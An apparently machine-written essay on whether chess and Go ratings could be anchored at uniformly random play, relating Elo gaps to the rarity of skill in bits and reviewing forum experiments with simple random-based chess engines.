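# Putting random play at the bottom of a rating scale to measure how rare skill is

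## Ratings, rarity and the proposal to put random play at zero

An Elo rating is a number that measures a player's strength at a game such as chess or Go. Rating bodies calculate it from game results. A win raises the rating a lot if the opponent is stronger, and barely at all if the opponent is much weaker. The method is named after Arpad Elo (1903–92), who described it in a 1978 book, *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it in 1970. On FIDE's scale, most grandmasters are rated around 2500 and a few players reach 2800. Chess programs, which are rated on separate lists, reach about 3500.

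Only the differences between ratings mean anything. The 100-point gap between a player rated 2500 and one rated 2400 helps predict the result of a match between them, but a rating of 2500 alone is like a height measured from an unknown floor. Some chess programmers have wanted to set the zero point at the level of the *random mover*, a player that picks every move uniformly at random from the legal ones. This reference point needs no human opponents, and anybody can reproduce it. A more ambitious hope is that a scale starting there would show how rare a given level of skill is, in the sense of how many random ways of playing one would have to try before finding one as good.

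### What a rating gap predicts

The Elo formula turns the difference between two ratings into an *expected score*, the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Following Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, if player A stands D points above player B, then A's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When the rating gap D is 0, the score is 0.5. When D = 200, the power of ten is about 0.316, so the score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. When D = 400, the odds are 10 to 1 and the score is 10/11, or about 0.91. The formula can also be solved for the rating gap that corresponds to a match result: D = 400 × log10(score / (1 − score)). A player who takes 99 points from 100 games has odds of 99 to 1, which corresponds to a rating about 798 points above the opponent's.

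Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds. If A is a 10-to-1 favourite over B, and B is a 10-to-1 favourite over C, the formula makes A a 100-to-1 favourite over C, even if A and C never meet. This property, called *additivity*, is an assumption about players that the algebra cannot guarantee. Berg gives one model that produces it, in which each player's performance is a random draw from a bell-like curve (a Gumbel distribution) and the better performance wins. Every player's curve has the same shape and width, so players differ only in their average performance. Berg calls this restrictive, since strong players may well be more consistent than weak ones.

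Berg found that the formula roughly predicted the results of about 2.1 million games between humans rated 2000 or more, though the weaker player did slightly better than predicted when the rating gap was large. But in nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2900, the stronger program did better than predicted. Neither set of games includes players anywhere near as weak as a random mover.

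The scale has no fixed zero because the formula uses only D, the difference between two ratings, and adding the same constant to both leaves D unchanged. Regan, Macieja and Haworth point out in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that if 1000 had been added to every rating in 1971, and to the starting rating of everyone who joined later, the order of players today would be identical. Sven Schüle made a similar point in *Standard candles*, a discussion on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers. He wrote that FIDE could set Magnus Carlsen, long the top-rated player, at +500, which would put players now around 1850 at −500, and the system would work as before.

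Another way to make a rating depend less on the pool of players is to base it on the quality of a player's moves, as Regan and colleagues do. They use a chess program to evaluate each position, then convert the player's average loss from inaccuracies into an "intrinsic" rating with a linear formula, 3571 − 15,413 × (expected error per move). Error-free play therefore rates just under 3600. But they fitted the formula to games by humans with known FIDE ratings, so the intrinsic ratings still depend on where FIDE's scale puts zero.

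### Skill as improbability

The second quantity comes from a different literature. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure for anything that steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. It requires an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of weighing how large any set of them is. The measure, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

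*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) gives a small example with eight equally weighted outcomes. If someone achieves the second best, two of the eight are at least that good, a share of 1/4, so the achievement is worth 2 bits. The best outcome would be worth 3 bits. Each further bit halves the remaining share, so a one-in-a-million outcome is worth 19.9 bits.

The measure depends only on the order of outcomes and ignores how much better one is than the next, whereas a rating depends on the size of scores. The LessWrong post *How to measure optimisation power* objects that bits show how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is, so a machine might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one and only slightly better. A commenter there gives an example in which solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One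 bit is enough to reach 0.99, and the next hundred bits together can add no more than 0.01. The commenter attributes this to the problem, which happens to be easy to solve nearly perfectly, rather than to a fault in the measure. That seems right, but it does mean that rarities and scores can be spaced very differently.

mattmacdermott tried to make the measure take account of size by using the fraction of the expected value above the worst outcome that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. This fails when a catastrophe with zero probability is added to the list of outcomes. The measured optimization falls towards zero, because nearly all the value now comes from avoiding something that was never going to happen. The post leaves the problem unsolved.

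Another commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* compares two puzzles that a blind guesser solves equally often. One is a subtraction, and the other is to find values that make a complicated logical formula true, a problem with no known fast method. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction, so results with the same number of bits can come from a trivial method or require a powerful one. Bits measure how many blind tries a result would take, but a player who became good through study or training made very few blind tries.

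### From outcomes to policies

A chess player produces a new outcome in each game, so the natural thing to measure is the player's *policy*, a complete rule for choosing a move in every situation that can arise. Yudkowsky notes that the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did their work once, while the machine had to choose its moves in each game separately. His essay allows for measuring policies, since it also discusses how improbably good a whole plan is relative to a measure over all possible plans.

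For a game the definition goes as follows. Fix an opponent, or a field of opponents, and let each policy's worth be its expected score against them. Choose a *base distribution*, which is a probability distribution over policies. The *rarity* of a policy is then

rarity = −log2 (chance that a policy drawn from the base distribution scores at least as much)

This scale does have a zero of its own, though random play is not on it. The worst policy has a rarity of 0 bits, because every draw does at least as well. A policy in the exact middle has 1 bit. The random mover, for its part, scores the average of what randomly drawn policies score, and an average reveals little about how thin the top end of the distribution is. (In some cases a calculation does connect a random mover's chance of winning with the rarity of winning policies.)

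How rare a skill appears depends heavily on the base distribution, which is easy to overlook. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the question of what is being tried in "a million random tries", and how the tries are drawn. In a toy task, a pole leans left or right by one of ten amounts, giving 20 possible situations. The player must push left or right in each, and only a policy that pushes towards the lean in all 20 keeps the pole up. Here are three ways to draw a policy at random.

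- Flip a coin for each of the 20 situations, which is uniform choice over legal moves. One policy in 2^20 works, so the good policy has a rarity of 20 bits.
- Draw a tiny neural network with a single weight. It multiplies the lean by the weight and pushes in the direction of the result's sign. Every positive weight works. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the good policy has a rarity of 1 bit.
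- Flip coins to write a program. If the shortest program for "push towards the lean" is 12 bits long, the chance of writing it is at least 1 in 2^12, and the rarity is at most 12 bits.

The policy and its score are the same each time. Networks and short programs tend to produce rules that treat similar situations alike, while flipping a coin for each situation does not.

The effect also appears outside toy problems. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated large numbers of small neural networks with random weights and scored them, without training, on standard control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test problems for learning programs. Many of the networks did well, which showed that a few popular benchmarks are trivial. Good policies for those tasks are common among random networks, but the experiment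 doesn't show how common they are among policies that choose each action independently.

Even defining random play as "uniform over legal moves" leaves open what counts as a move. A chess pawn that reaches the last rank can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and programs normally list these as four moves. With 20 other legal moves, a random player therefore has a 4 in 24 chance of promoting the pawn. If the push counted as one move and the piece were chosen afterwards, the chance would be 1 in 21.

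### The quarrel over the default

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also uses a baseline, which it calls the default distribution. This is what one would expect to happen if nobody acted, or if somebody took some default action. Readers disagreed about whether there is a principled way to choose it.

One commenter argued that finding the default distribution "is the entire problem, basically". A measure of optimization ought to reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. But that requires knowing how likely someone is to get a taco in each place without trying, which is already most of what the measure was meant to provide. The commenter also disliked making a fact about an agent depend on probabilities, which describe what an observer believes.

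A reply used the example of a room-tidying robot. The owner thinks the room has a 1 in 2048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot. With the robot the room is tidy, so the robot gets 11 bits. The owner can know exactly how the robot works, because the bits measure the distance between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. An objector answered that someone who knows everything about the world would see only one possible outcome, and so would have nothing to measure the distance from. The robot's defender then offered to replace the hypothetical with an experiment that sets up the same messy room twice and records the result with the robot and without it.

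Another commenter thought that any such measure must assume a default. If the possible outcomes are "the laws of physics hold" and a huge number of ways they might break, all weighted equally, then anything at all counts as an extremely powerful optimizer for keeping physics intact. On this view, a measure presented as having no default still has an unstated one.

Board games are close to the best case for this argument. The rules list the options in each position, so nobody has to guess what they are, and the controlled experiment is easy to run by replacing the player with a random mover. The pole example still applies, though, because the rules of chess define which moves are legal but assign no probabilities to them. Uniform choice is the simplest way to supply those probabilities. That simplicity is a decent reason to adopt it as a convention, but a weaker reason to think that the resulting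 number of bits is *the* rarity of a grandmaster.

### Why nobody can sample a grandmaster

If everyone accepts a base distribution, the obvious way to measure a policy's rarity is to draw policies from it, play them against the chosen opponents, and count how many do as well. This works for weak play but takes too long for strong play. For a policy with a rarity of 60 bits, finding a single example takes 2^60, or about 10^18, draws on average. At a million policies a second, that is about 36,000 years, assuming that testing a policy takes no longer than drawing it. A single success would also give only a rough estimate of the rarity. Estimating the underlying probability to within about 10 percent would take about a hundred successes.

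A search that finds nothing gives only a lower bound on rarity. After a billion failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of success on each try is below 3 in a billion, and so that the rarity is above 28 bits. Doubling the computation raises that bound by one bit.

Sixty bits is not much. The chance of randomly choosing one of three good moves among thirty legal ones at each of forty turns is 1 in 10^40, or 133 bits, for a single game against one fixed opponent. Yudkowsky conceded that exact values could not be obtained for the vast majority of real problems and offered the measure as an ideal to aim at.

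Direct matches between the best program and a random mover are also an impractical way to measure the gap between them. If the program were rated 3600 points higher, the Elo formula would give the random mover odds of 1 to 10^9, so it would score about one point every billion games.

A large rating gap can be measured in small steps with a *rating ladder*, a series of players of rising strength in which each plays only those near it. If neighbours are 200 points apart, a match of 1000 games without draws measures each gap with a standard error of about 13 points. Eighteen such steps cover 3600 points in 18,000 games, far fewer than the billion needed for a direct measurement, and if the errors are independent they combine to about 55 points. The method assumes that rating gaps add. The total is a *chained gap*, a sum over the players in between, and no match between the top and bottom players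 has tested it.

The bottom of the ladder still has to be tied to random play. One way is to make the random mover the lowest player on the ladder. Another is to draw random policies, count how rare the better ones are, and have those better ones play the ladder's lowest player. Both methods create a *junction* between random play and everything above it, and the hope is that measurements made there with little effort will apply all the way up the ladder.

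### Dailey's zero

Chess programmers came to the idea without any theory of optimization. *Standard candles*, an online discussion named after the objects of known brightness that astronomers use to measure distances, opened with a plan by Steven Edwards, who posts as sje. Edwards wanted to find the random mover's rating by replacing more and more of a strong program's moves with random ones. In the same discussion, Don Dailey, co-author of the chess program Komodo, proposed fixing uniformly random play at zero as "the absolute standard". Every other rating system could then be converted to this scale, much as one converts between Fahrenheit, Celsius and Kelvin. Dailey had first suggested such a zero years before.

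The proposal was meant to address rating drift. Rating pools inflate and deflate over time, so people who want to compare players decades apart have to build chains of opponents back to players such as Capablanca or Morphy. A fixed point would settle some of the arguments over these comparisons. Another reason to define the random mover's rating rather than measure it was that a measured rating would depend on the playing conditions. Programs get stronger on faster hardware, and humans play far worse in blitz than at tournament speed, so Dailey estimated that the random mover would rate 500 points higher in a blitz event than in a slow one, even though its play would be the same. When asked what its rating really is, Dailey answered that there is no such number until somebody specifies the conditions.

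Daniel Shawul saw no merit in the proposal. Ratings are relative, so any player can serve as the *anchor*, the player whose rating is fixed by choice, and random play has no special claim to that role. It is also an awkward choice because so few opponents are near its level. Shawul is right about predictions, since the formula gives the same ones whatever the anchor. Dailey replied that a benchmark should outlast the programs and players of its day. Any frozen program would do that in principle, but Dailey had tried something similar by writing a specification for a simple standard Go-playing program, and people who implemented it added small improvements, which defeated the purpose. Random play is less open to such changes because its specification is only "choose a legal move at random".

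A player can do worse than random play. Shawul gave the example of a program that plays ordinary chess as if it were losing chess, where the aim is to lose. The word "absolute" is therefore misleading, since it suggests the Kelvin scale, whose zero is the lowest possible temperature. Random play is more like the melting point of ice, the zero of the Celsius scale, which is easy to reproduce anywhere but has plenty of room below it.

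One contributor, Miguel Ballicora, wanted more than a convention. He observed that a random mover plays the same at every time control and thought this might be a first step towards an absolute scale. He also suspected a link between such a scale and the "entropic properties of move selection". He did not develop the idea there, but it is the closest the thread comes to discussing rarity.

Dailey acknowledged that nobody can get an accurate rating by playing a random mover against Komodo. Dailey guessed that even a program that looks one move ahead would concede a win or a draw to the random mover only once in hundreds or thousands of games. The scale therefore needs *bridge players*, built or chosen to fill the gap. Because Elo is "not 100% transitive", the choice of bridge players and the testing conditions can change the result. Dailey wanted a formal procedure for both, and hoped at first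 only to get within two or three hundred points.

The proposal came up again in *Absolute ELO scale*, a later TalkChess thread, where Niculae Ionita asked whether there was any theoretical problem with putting random play at zero. H. G. Muller, a veteran engine author, called the definition logical but warned that a second series of bridging engines might give "a totally different rating". Uri Blass replied with the example of an engine that plays like Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, when it has White and at random when it has Black. No single rating describes this engine, because it scores 50 percent against nearly any human and so appears to be as strong as whichever players it faces, from club players to grandmasters.

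More recently, a LessWrong user asked for a measure of chess ability that does not depend on human players. The user wrote that perfect play would be the ideal reference but that, because chess is unsolved, random play seemed the natural choice. If random play were rated near zero and Stockfish near 3600, random play would beat Stockfish in about one game in a billion. Nobody could measure that directly, so one would have to build a series of weaker and noisier engines, each a few hundred points below the last, and compare each with the next.

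Ratings and rarities are both logarithms, but no single rate converts one into the other in every game. Doubling the odds of winning adds 400 × log10(2), or about 120 rating points, so one possible rate is 120 points per bit of rarity. At that rate, a program 3600 points above random play has a rarity of 30 bits, or about one policy in a billion. A computer that tested 10,000 random policies a second would then find a world-beating chess player in a little over a day, which nobody expects to happen. The rate also fails in a game that is mostly dice. The best policy there might score only 0.55 against a random mover, a gap of 35 points, and still require the one right choice at each of 100 two-way decisions, a rarity of 100 bits. The zero used in the chess and Go experiments can't measure rarity as people hoped unless a given distance in win probability equals a given distance in rarity, which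 the experiments still have to establish.

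## Random play against a perfect opponent: what can be calculated

Rating points convert exactly into bits of rarity in one case, when the random mover plays a deterministic opponent S, which always makes the same choice in the same situation. If the random mover plays Black, its chance of winning equals the share of all deterministic policies that beat S with Black.

### Why the chance equals the share

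A deterministic policy can be written as a table with one row for every possible history, meaning the complete list of moves so far. Each row gives the move to play next. To draw a policy uniformly at random, we fill each row with one of the legal moves, all equally likely, independently of the other rows.

When the finished table plays against S, the game uses only a few dozen rows. The history grows with every move, so the game never uses a row twice, and each row it reaches holds an independent pick. The random mover's picks are also independent. They are made during the game rather than before it, but this does not affect the chance of winning. If one table in 300 beats S, the random mover beats S in one game out of 300 on average.

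This is part of Kuhn's theorem, which Harold Kuhn proved in 1953. The theorem connects two kinds of randomness, which Foo and Schipper (2025) describe in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*. A player can pick a complete plan at random before play starts, or can randomize separately at each decision. Kuhn showed that separate randomizing can reproduce every random choice of plan if and only if players remember everything they have seen and done. Random play requires only the reverse, turning separate choices into a random plan, which is possible whenever no decision comes up twice.

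The standard example of a decision that comes up twice is the absentminded driver, which appears in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026). In a simple version, the driver gets home by going straight on at the first junction and turning at the second, but cannot tell the two apart. A driver who follows a deterministic policy never gets home, because they either turn too early or never turn. Tossing a coin at each junction gets the driver home a quarter of the time. Chess positions can also recur, so the rows of the table have to be histories rather than board positions.

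If p is the share of policies that beat S, and there are no draws, the random mover's expected score is p and the rarity of beating S is −log2(p). When p is small, the rate of 120 points per bit therefore holds here, though it fails in general, and each rating point corresponds to about 0.0083 bits. Draws add at most one bit of uncertainty, because if the random mover's expected score is s, the share of policies that at least draw with S is between s and 2s.

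The equality holds only if S is deterministic. A reader of *Chess Elo of random play*, a question that Shankar Sivarajan posted on LessWrong, imagined an engine that flips a coin before each game and plays either as Stockfish or as its opposite, "Worstfish". The random mover would average about half a point per game against this engine, but so would nearly every other policy, because each would lose to Stockfish and beat Worstfish. The random mover's score therefore doesn't mean that half of all policies beat the engine.

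### Beating S is not being as strong as S

A rating gap measured directly between the random mover and S would measure how rare it is to *beat* S, but an absolute scale is meant to measure how rare it is to *play as well as* S, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose S has White, always opens with the pawn moves f3 and g4, and plays perfectly from then on. These moves expose White's king, and Black can give mate on the second move by bringing the queen to h4. Black must first let the queen out by moving the king's pawn one or two squares, and these are 2 of the 20 legal moves. The mate is then 1 of 30 legal moves, so a random mover gives this mate in one game in 300 (2/20 × 1/30). If it loses all the others, S stands 990 points above it, and beating S has a rarity of 8.2 bits. But a policy needs the right entry in only two rows of its table to beat S. Against anyone who opens differently,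 such policies are no better than random ones.

In the TalkChess thread *10 years of Computer Chess* (November 2012), Uri Blass imagined eight identical players that play perfectly while the position is a draw but resign as soon as they are winning. They enter a tournament with the random mover and a perfect player, and everyone plays 100 games against everyone else. If chess is a draw with best play, the random mover blunders against the eight, they resign, and it scores about 800 points out of 900. The perfect player never blunders, so it only draws with the eight and scores about 500. The random mover would therefore get the highest rating. Kai Laskos replied that a tournament of N players has N(N − 1)/2 pairings (45 here), which a rating list describes with only N − 1 differences (9 here), in the hope that nothing this absurd happens.

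Real programs have exploitable weaknesses as well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. One of them won more than 95 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than the best humans, and it still won 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It won by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human amateurs beat this adversarial program, but any count of the policies that beat KataGo would include programs like it.

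Testing policies against more opponents would weed them out, but rating would no longer track rarity. Take 20 deterministic opponents who play White, each opening with a different one of the 20 legal first moves, and suppose each loses to one policy in 1000. Games that start differently use different rows of the table, so the chances multiply, and only one policy in 10^60 beats all 20, a rarity of 199 bits. The rating, however, depends on the average score. The random mover still wins one game in 1000 against each opponent, so its expected average is still 1/1000 and the gap is still 1200 points.

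### How bad can random play be?

Nobody has built a perfect chess player, but we can put a limit on how badly the random mover would do against one. In the 2012 thread, Don Dailey argued that random play cannot be infinitely bad. A random mover could happen to pick the best move every turn for a whole game and get a draw. The chance is minute but greater than zero, so the rating gap must be finite.

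A short LessWrong post attaches numbers to the argument, using Claude Shannon's rough figures of 35 legal moves per position and 40 moves per game. It assumes that only one of the 35 moves preserves the draw each time. The random mover then holds the draw with probability 35^(−40), and earns half a point for it:

expected score = 0.5 × 35^(−40) ≈ 8.6 × 10^(−63)

gap = 400 × log10(1 / (8.6 × 10^(−63))) ≈ 24,800 points

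The post gives 24,520 because it rounds the expected score to 5 × 10^(−62), which is nearly six times too high. (It then adds 477, the random mover's rating in a tournament of odd chess programs, to get a rating for perfect play.) The answer is the same if chess is a forced win for one colour, because the random mover can then win with that colour but always loses with the other.

Games between computers average about 64 moves, and using that length raises the limit to 39,600 points. *God's Chess Rating* (2021) instead assumes 20 legal moves and 20 turns, while Miguel Ballicora tried two sets of numbers in the TalkChess thread. The table shows the gap for each set of figures, calculated with the formula above.

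| Proposed by | Chance of a safe move | Moves | Chance of a draw | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *God's Chess Rating* | 1 in 20 | 20 | 1 × 10^(−26) | 10,500 |
| LessWrong post | 1 in 35 | 40 | 2 × 10^(−62) | 24,800 |
| Ballicora | 1 in 20 | 60 | 9 × 10^(−79) | 31,300 |
| LessWrong post | 1 in 35 | 64 | 2 × 10^(−99) | 39,600 |
| Ballicora | 1 in 40 | 100 | 6 × 10^(−161) | 64,200 |

Ballicora's own results were 32,000 and 66,000 because he used a slightly different constant and ignored the difference between half a point and a full point.

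These are upper limits rather than estimates, since most positions have more than one safe move. With three safe moves out of 35, the 40-move figure drops to 17,200. The assumed game length is a weaker part of the calculation. A perfect player has no reason to let the game end after 40 moves, and Blass doubted that anybody could force a draw in 60. He also pointed out that some safe moves keep the draw but leave fewer safe moves next time, so random play gets into positions that are harder and harder to hold. Blass put the chance of a draw below 1 in 10^100, a gap of more than 40,000 points. Dailey agreed that 60 moves was probably too few but said that another 10,000 or 20,000 points made no difference to the argument. That's fair, but 24,800 is then an upper limit only for games of 40 moves. The rules of chess allow games of more than 5000 moves, and at one safe move in 35, the limit for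 a game that long would be over 3 million points.

One recorded draw against a real deterministic program is enough to set a lower bound on a random mover's expected score against it, without guessing. Let M be the product of the numbers of legal moves the program's opponent had at each turn. The random mover has at least a 1 in M chance of repeating that game move for move, so its expected score is at least 1/(2M).

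Sven Schüle objected to Dailey that a player who wins every game has no finite rating, because the formula breaks down at a score of exactly 1. Dailey was right that the true gap is finite, because the perfect player's expected score is slightly below 1. But Schüle's objection holds for any match that people could actually play, since the score would be exactly 1 and the match would give only a lower limit on the gap.

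### Where strong players would stand

The LessWrong post also considers a "sensible" player, who avoids ridiculous moves and picks at random among three reasonable ones. If one of the three is always safe, this player draws a 40-move game with probability 3^(−40) and is at most 7750 points below perfect play (the post gives 7720, for the same reason as before). For a 64-move game, the limit is 12,300 points. Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2882, is surely stronger than this player, so by the 40-move figure perfect play would be rated at most 10,600 on the human scale. The argument fails in any position where the only saving move looks ridiculous.

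Kenneth Regan's estimates, which start from the best players, are much lower. *Chess Knightmare and Turing's Dream* (2012) suggests that perfect play may rate as low as 3600. If Viswanathan Anand, then world champion and rated around 2800, could draw just two games in a hundred against a perfect player, the gap between them would be only about 800 points. In the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan calls a player "top-class" if it scores at least 0.25 on average against every possible opponent. He finds it plausible that the best programs already meet this standard when they have plenty of time and randomize their play a little. Without that randomness, an opponent who knew the program could steer it into its own mistakes. If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be rated more than about 200 points above it.

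Laskos concluded in the TalkChess thread that Regan's figures are compatible with a gap of tens of thousands of points between random and perfect play if nearly all of it lies below the level of ordinary chess programs. With the random mover at 0 and perfect play at 30,000, Laskos put the best programs of 2012 at perhaps 28,000. A program that looks one move ahead and counts only the value of the pieces would be at about 25,000, so sixty years of progress in computer chess would account for the 3000 points between the two.

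These calculations depend heavily on how often a player finds a safe move. Schüle gave the example of a strong player who finds one 80 percent of the time. Over 60 moves, that player would draw with a perfect opponent about once in 650,000 games, which corresponds to a rating gap of roughly 2400 points. At 99 percent, the player would draw more than half the games, and the gap would be 170 points.

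### More than one kind of perfect play

"Perfect play" has at least two meanings. One is never making a move that worsens the theoretical result, turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. If chess is a draw, nearly all first moves probably pass this test, and a player who always chose at random among the moves that pass would end up in poor positions that could still be drawn. It would never lose, but it might hardly ever beat Stockfish. The other meaning is scoring as much as possible against a particular opponent. A player who did this would make an objectively bad move if it knew the opponent would fail to punish it. An engine author who commented on the LessWrong post thought the two kinds of player might be thousands of rating points apart in results against Stockfish.

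Haworth (2003), in *Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, shows how much the choice among moves that are equally good in theory can matter. Haworth defines artificial endgame players with a single competence setting, c. At c = 0 the player moves at random. The higher c is, the more the player favours good moves, and below zero it favours bad ones. Haworth used these players to study two games in which grandmaster Walter Browne, with a queen, tried to beat the computer BELLE, which had a rook and a complete table of best moves. BELLE drew the first game under the 50-move rule and lost the second on exactly the fiftieth move. It apparently chose at random among moves that were equally good in theory. In one position, one such move would have held out longer against weak opponents and another against strong ones. Haworth calculated that better choices would have gained BELLE about a quarter of a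 move in the second game, perhaps enough for another draw.

The random mover's results also depend on how the perfect player chooses among safe moves. If it chose at random, the game might end in an early draw by repetition. Blass assumed a perfect player that avoids such draws, which is partly why his estimate of the random mover's chances was so low.

### One in a billion, or far less?

If the best program stands 3600 points above the random mover, the random mover's expected score against it is one point per billion games. There are several reasons to think this score is much too high.

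One reader of *Chess Elo of random play* considered a random mover with two rooks against a lone king, an enormous advantage. The rooks have 28 moves between them. By the reader's count, one brings mate a step closer, one takes it a step further away, three lose a rook and the other 23 change nothing. The reader concluded that losing a rook is about 435 times as likely as giving mate. That number follows if mate is four steps away. Let h(k) be the chance of giving mate before losing a rook when the random mover has already made k steps. Only five moves matter, so

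h(k) = (h(k+1) + h(k−1)) / 5

h(1) is four times h(0) because there is nothing to undo at the start. h(2), h(3) and h(4) are 19, 91 and 436 times h(0). Since h(4) is 1, the chance of mate from the start, h(0), is 1 in 436. The reader also found that mate is harder with one rook left, because a larger share of the moves gives the rook away.

The argument shows that random movers rarely win won positions, but this affects their ratings less than it might seem. A lone king cannot give mate, so the random mover can't lose this endgame and gets at least half a point from it. Drawing instead of winning halves its score, and halving a small expected score widens the rating gap by only 120 points. The random mover's main difficulty is reaching such an endgame.

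In the discussion that sje opened, Blass guessed that the random mover had less than a 1 in 10^20 chance of beating Blass. This would put an ordinary human player at least 8000 points above random play, more than twice the gap that the 3600-point figure allows between random play and the best program in the world.

To draw one 40-move game in 500 million, and so average one point per billion games, the random mover would need about 61 percent of its legal moves to be safe on every turn. That may be realistic in the opening, but it is hard to believe once the random mover has started giving away pieces to a program that can exploit the advantage. However, the 3600-point gap is chained, while Blass's guess is about direct games, so both could be right if rating gaps do not add over such distances.

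## Matches between a random mover and slightly better players

Players at the bottom of the scale are close enough in strength for ordinary matches to measure the gaps between them and test whether those gaps add. Chess programmers have run millions of games at this level, beginning with random movers against each other.

### Random against random

In *Statistics on random chess games*, François Labelle simulated 29.28 billion games in which both sides chose uniformly at random among their legal moves. Of all games, 15.46 percent ended in checkmate and the rest were draws. In 65.99 percent of all games, neither side had enough pieces left to give mate. Another 12.01 percent ended under the 75-move rule (75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move), and 6.54 percent ended in stalemate, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move.

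White gave mate in 7.7340 percent of the games and Black in 7.7293 percent. With so many games, the difference is far too large to be chance, but it amounts to only about 0.016 rating points. Labelle theorizes that White gives more early mates because its pieces come out one move earlier. A check that fails to mate is risky, though, because the opponent has few legal replies and one of them often captures the checking piece. White therefore tends to lose material later, but too late to cancel the early advantage.

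Labelle counted only the draws that the rules impose automatically. Players may also claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, or when a position occurs for the third time. Steven Edwards included both rules in a run of 100,000 random games, which he reported in *From the random game department*, a TalkChess thread. Checkmate ended 15.4 percent of the games, almost the same as before. The 50-move rule ended 20 percent, and another 56 percent ended because too few pieces were left for checkmate. The average game lasted 168 moves by each side.

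### Two small improvements

Edwards, who posts as sje, then gave a random mover one extra rule: if a move gives checkmate, play it. In a million games against a plain random mover, this player (the "mater") won 532,416, lost 54,688 and drew 412,896. Its score and the resulting gap are

score = 0.532416 + 0.412896 / 2 = 0.7389

gap = 400 × log10(0.7389 / 0.2611) ≈ 181 points

Random play often leads to positions where a mate is available, but a plain random mover with thirty legal moves plays it only one time in thirty. The mater always plays the mate, and it beats a random mover about seven times as often as another random mover does.

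In the thread that nionita opened, Volker Annuss repeated the experiment with a different program. In 100,000 games the mater won 53,276, lost 5,507 and drew 41,217, a gap of 180.66 points, plus or minus 1.67. Edwards's result before rounding is 180.68. Such close agreement is partly luck, but it makes a programming fault unlikely.

The next player in sje's experiments, the "capturer", plays a random capture or pawn promotion when it has one, and a random legal move otherwise. Against a plain random mover it won 173,417 games, lost 2,649 and drew 823,934, which puts it 60 points above random play. The capturer rarely loses because it soon takes its opponent's pieces, but it seldom wins because it doesn't look for mate.

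When Edwards played the capturer against the mater, the capturer won 167,011 games, lost 41,362 and drew 791,627, which makes it 44 points stronger. Judging by the previous two matches, the mater should have been 121 points stronger.

The capturer beats the mater and both beat the random mover, so the order is consistent, but the rating gaps are not additive. The mater is 181 points above the random mover and the capturer is 44 points above the mater, so the capturer should be 225 points above the random mover and score 0.785 against it. It scored 0.585, which is a gap of 60 points. A million games fix each gap to within about half a point, so sampling error cannot explain the difference.

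Muller's warning that a second series of bridging engines might give a totally different rating therefore applies even to the first step. The capturer would be rated 225 with the mater as a bridge player, but 60 if tested directly against the random mover.

Rating lists deal with such conflicts by fitting one number per player to all the results together. When every pair of players has played the same number of games, the fitted ratings are in the same order as the total scores, which here are 58.8 percent for the mater, 57.4 percent for the capturer and 33.8 percent for the random mover. With random play at zero, the mater is rated about 120 and the capturer about 114, so the list would rank the mater first even though it lost to the capturer by four wins to one.

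### Why the capturer draws so often

Muller suspected that the capturer drew so often because of stalemates, but Edwards had not recorded how the draws came about and wanted somebody else to confirm the results first. In sje's thread, a forum member who posts as abulmo reported the results of 200,000 games for each of the three pairings, including how the draws came about. The gaps were 182, 60 and 44 points, almost the same as before. The table shows how the games ended, in percent, with Edwards's random games for comparison.

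| Players | Mate | Stalemate | Too few pieces | 50-move rule | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and random | 15.4 | 6.1 | 56.1 | 19.9 | 2.5 |
| Mater and random | 58.8 | 2.5 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Capturer and random | 17.5 | 57.0 | 17.2 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Capturer and mater | 20.9 | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

The capturer takes nearly everything its opponent has, until the opponent has only a king and perhaps a blocked pawn, neither of which can legally move. Muller suggested that the capturer would do better to leave the enemy knights alone, since they do little harm and would usually give the opponent a legal move.

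Dailey wondered whether avoiding stalemate is an improvement, because a draw is a good result for a player who is losing. Muller replied in sje's thread that the player without a legal move is almost always the weaker one. The capturer was probably three or four queens ahead in most of these games, and Muller was sure it would have won more than 99 percent of them by avoiding stalemate. If Muller is right, a capturer that avoided stalemate would stand about 326 points above random play instead of 60, based on abulmo's figures.

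The Elo formula treats a draw as half a win, so it rates two players who draw often as nearly equal. This is usually accurate for strong players, but most of the capturer's draws, against both the mater and the random mover, come from games it has completely dominated. A player that draws 82.4 percent of its games cannot score more than 0.588, even if it wins all the others, and that score corresponds to a gap of 62 points. The capturer's 60 points are therefore close to the maximum, and its very few losses have almost no effect on its rating.

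### Leaving out the draws

Ratings can also be calculated from wins and losses alone. Blass and Kaufman (2021), in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, discussed this for top engines. Blass pointed out that a draw could simply mean that the players start another game, and Larry Kaufman supplied the name "WILO", for wins and losses. The formula becomes

gap = 400 × log10(wins / losses)

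The mater won 532,416 games against the random mover and lost 54,688, which gives odds of 9.7 to 1, or a lead of 395 rating points. The capturer's odds against the random mover are 65 to 1.

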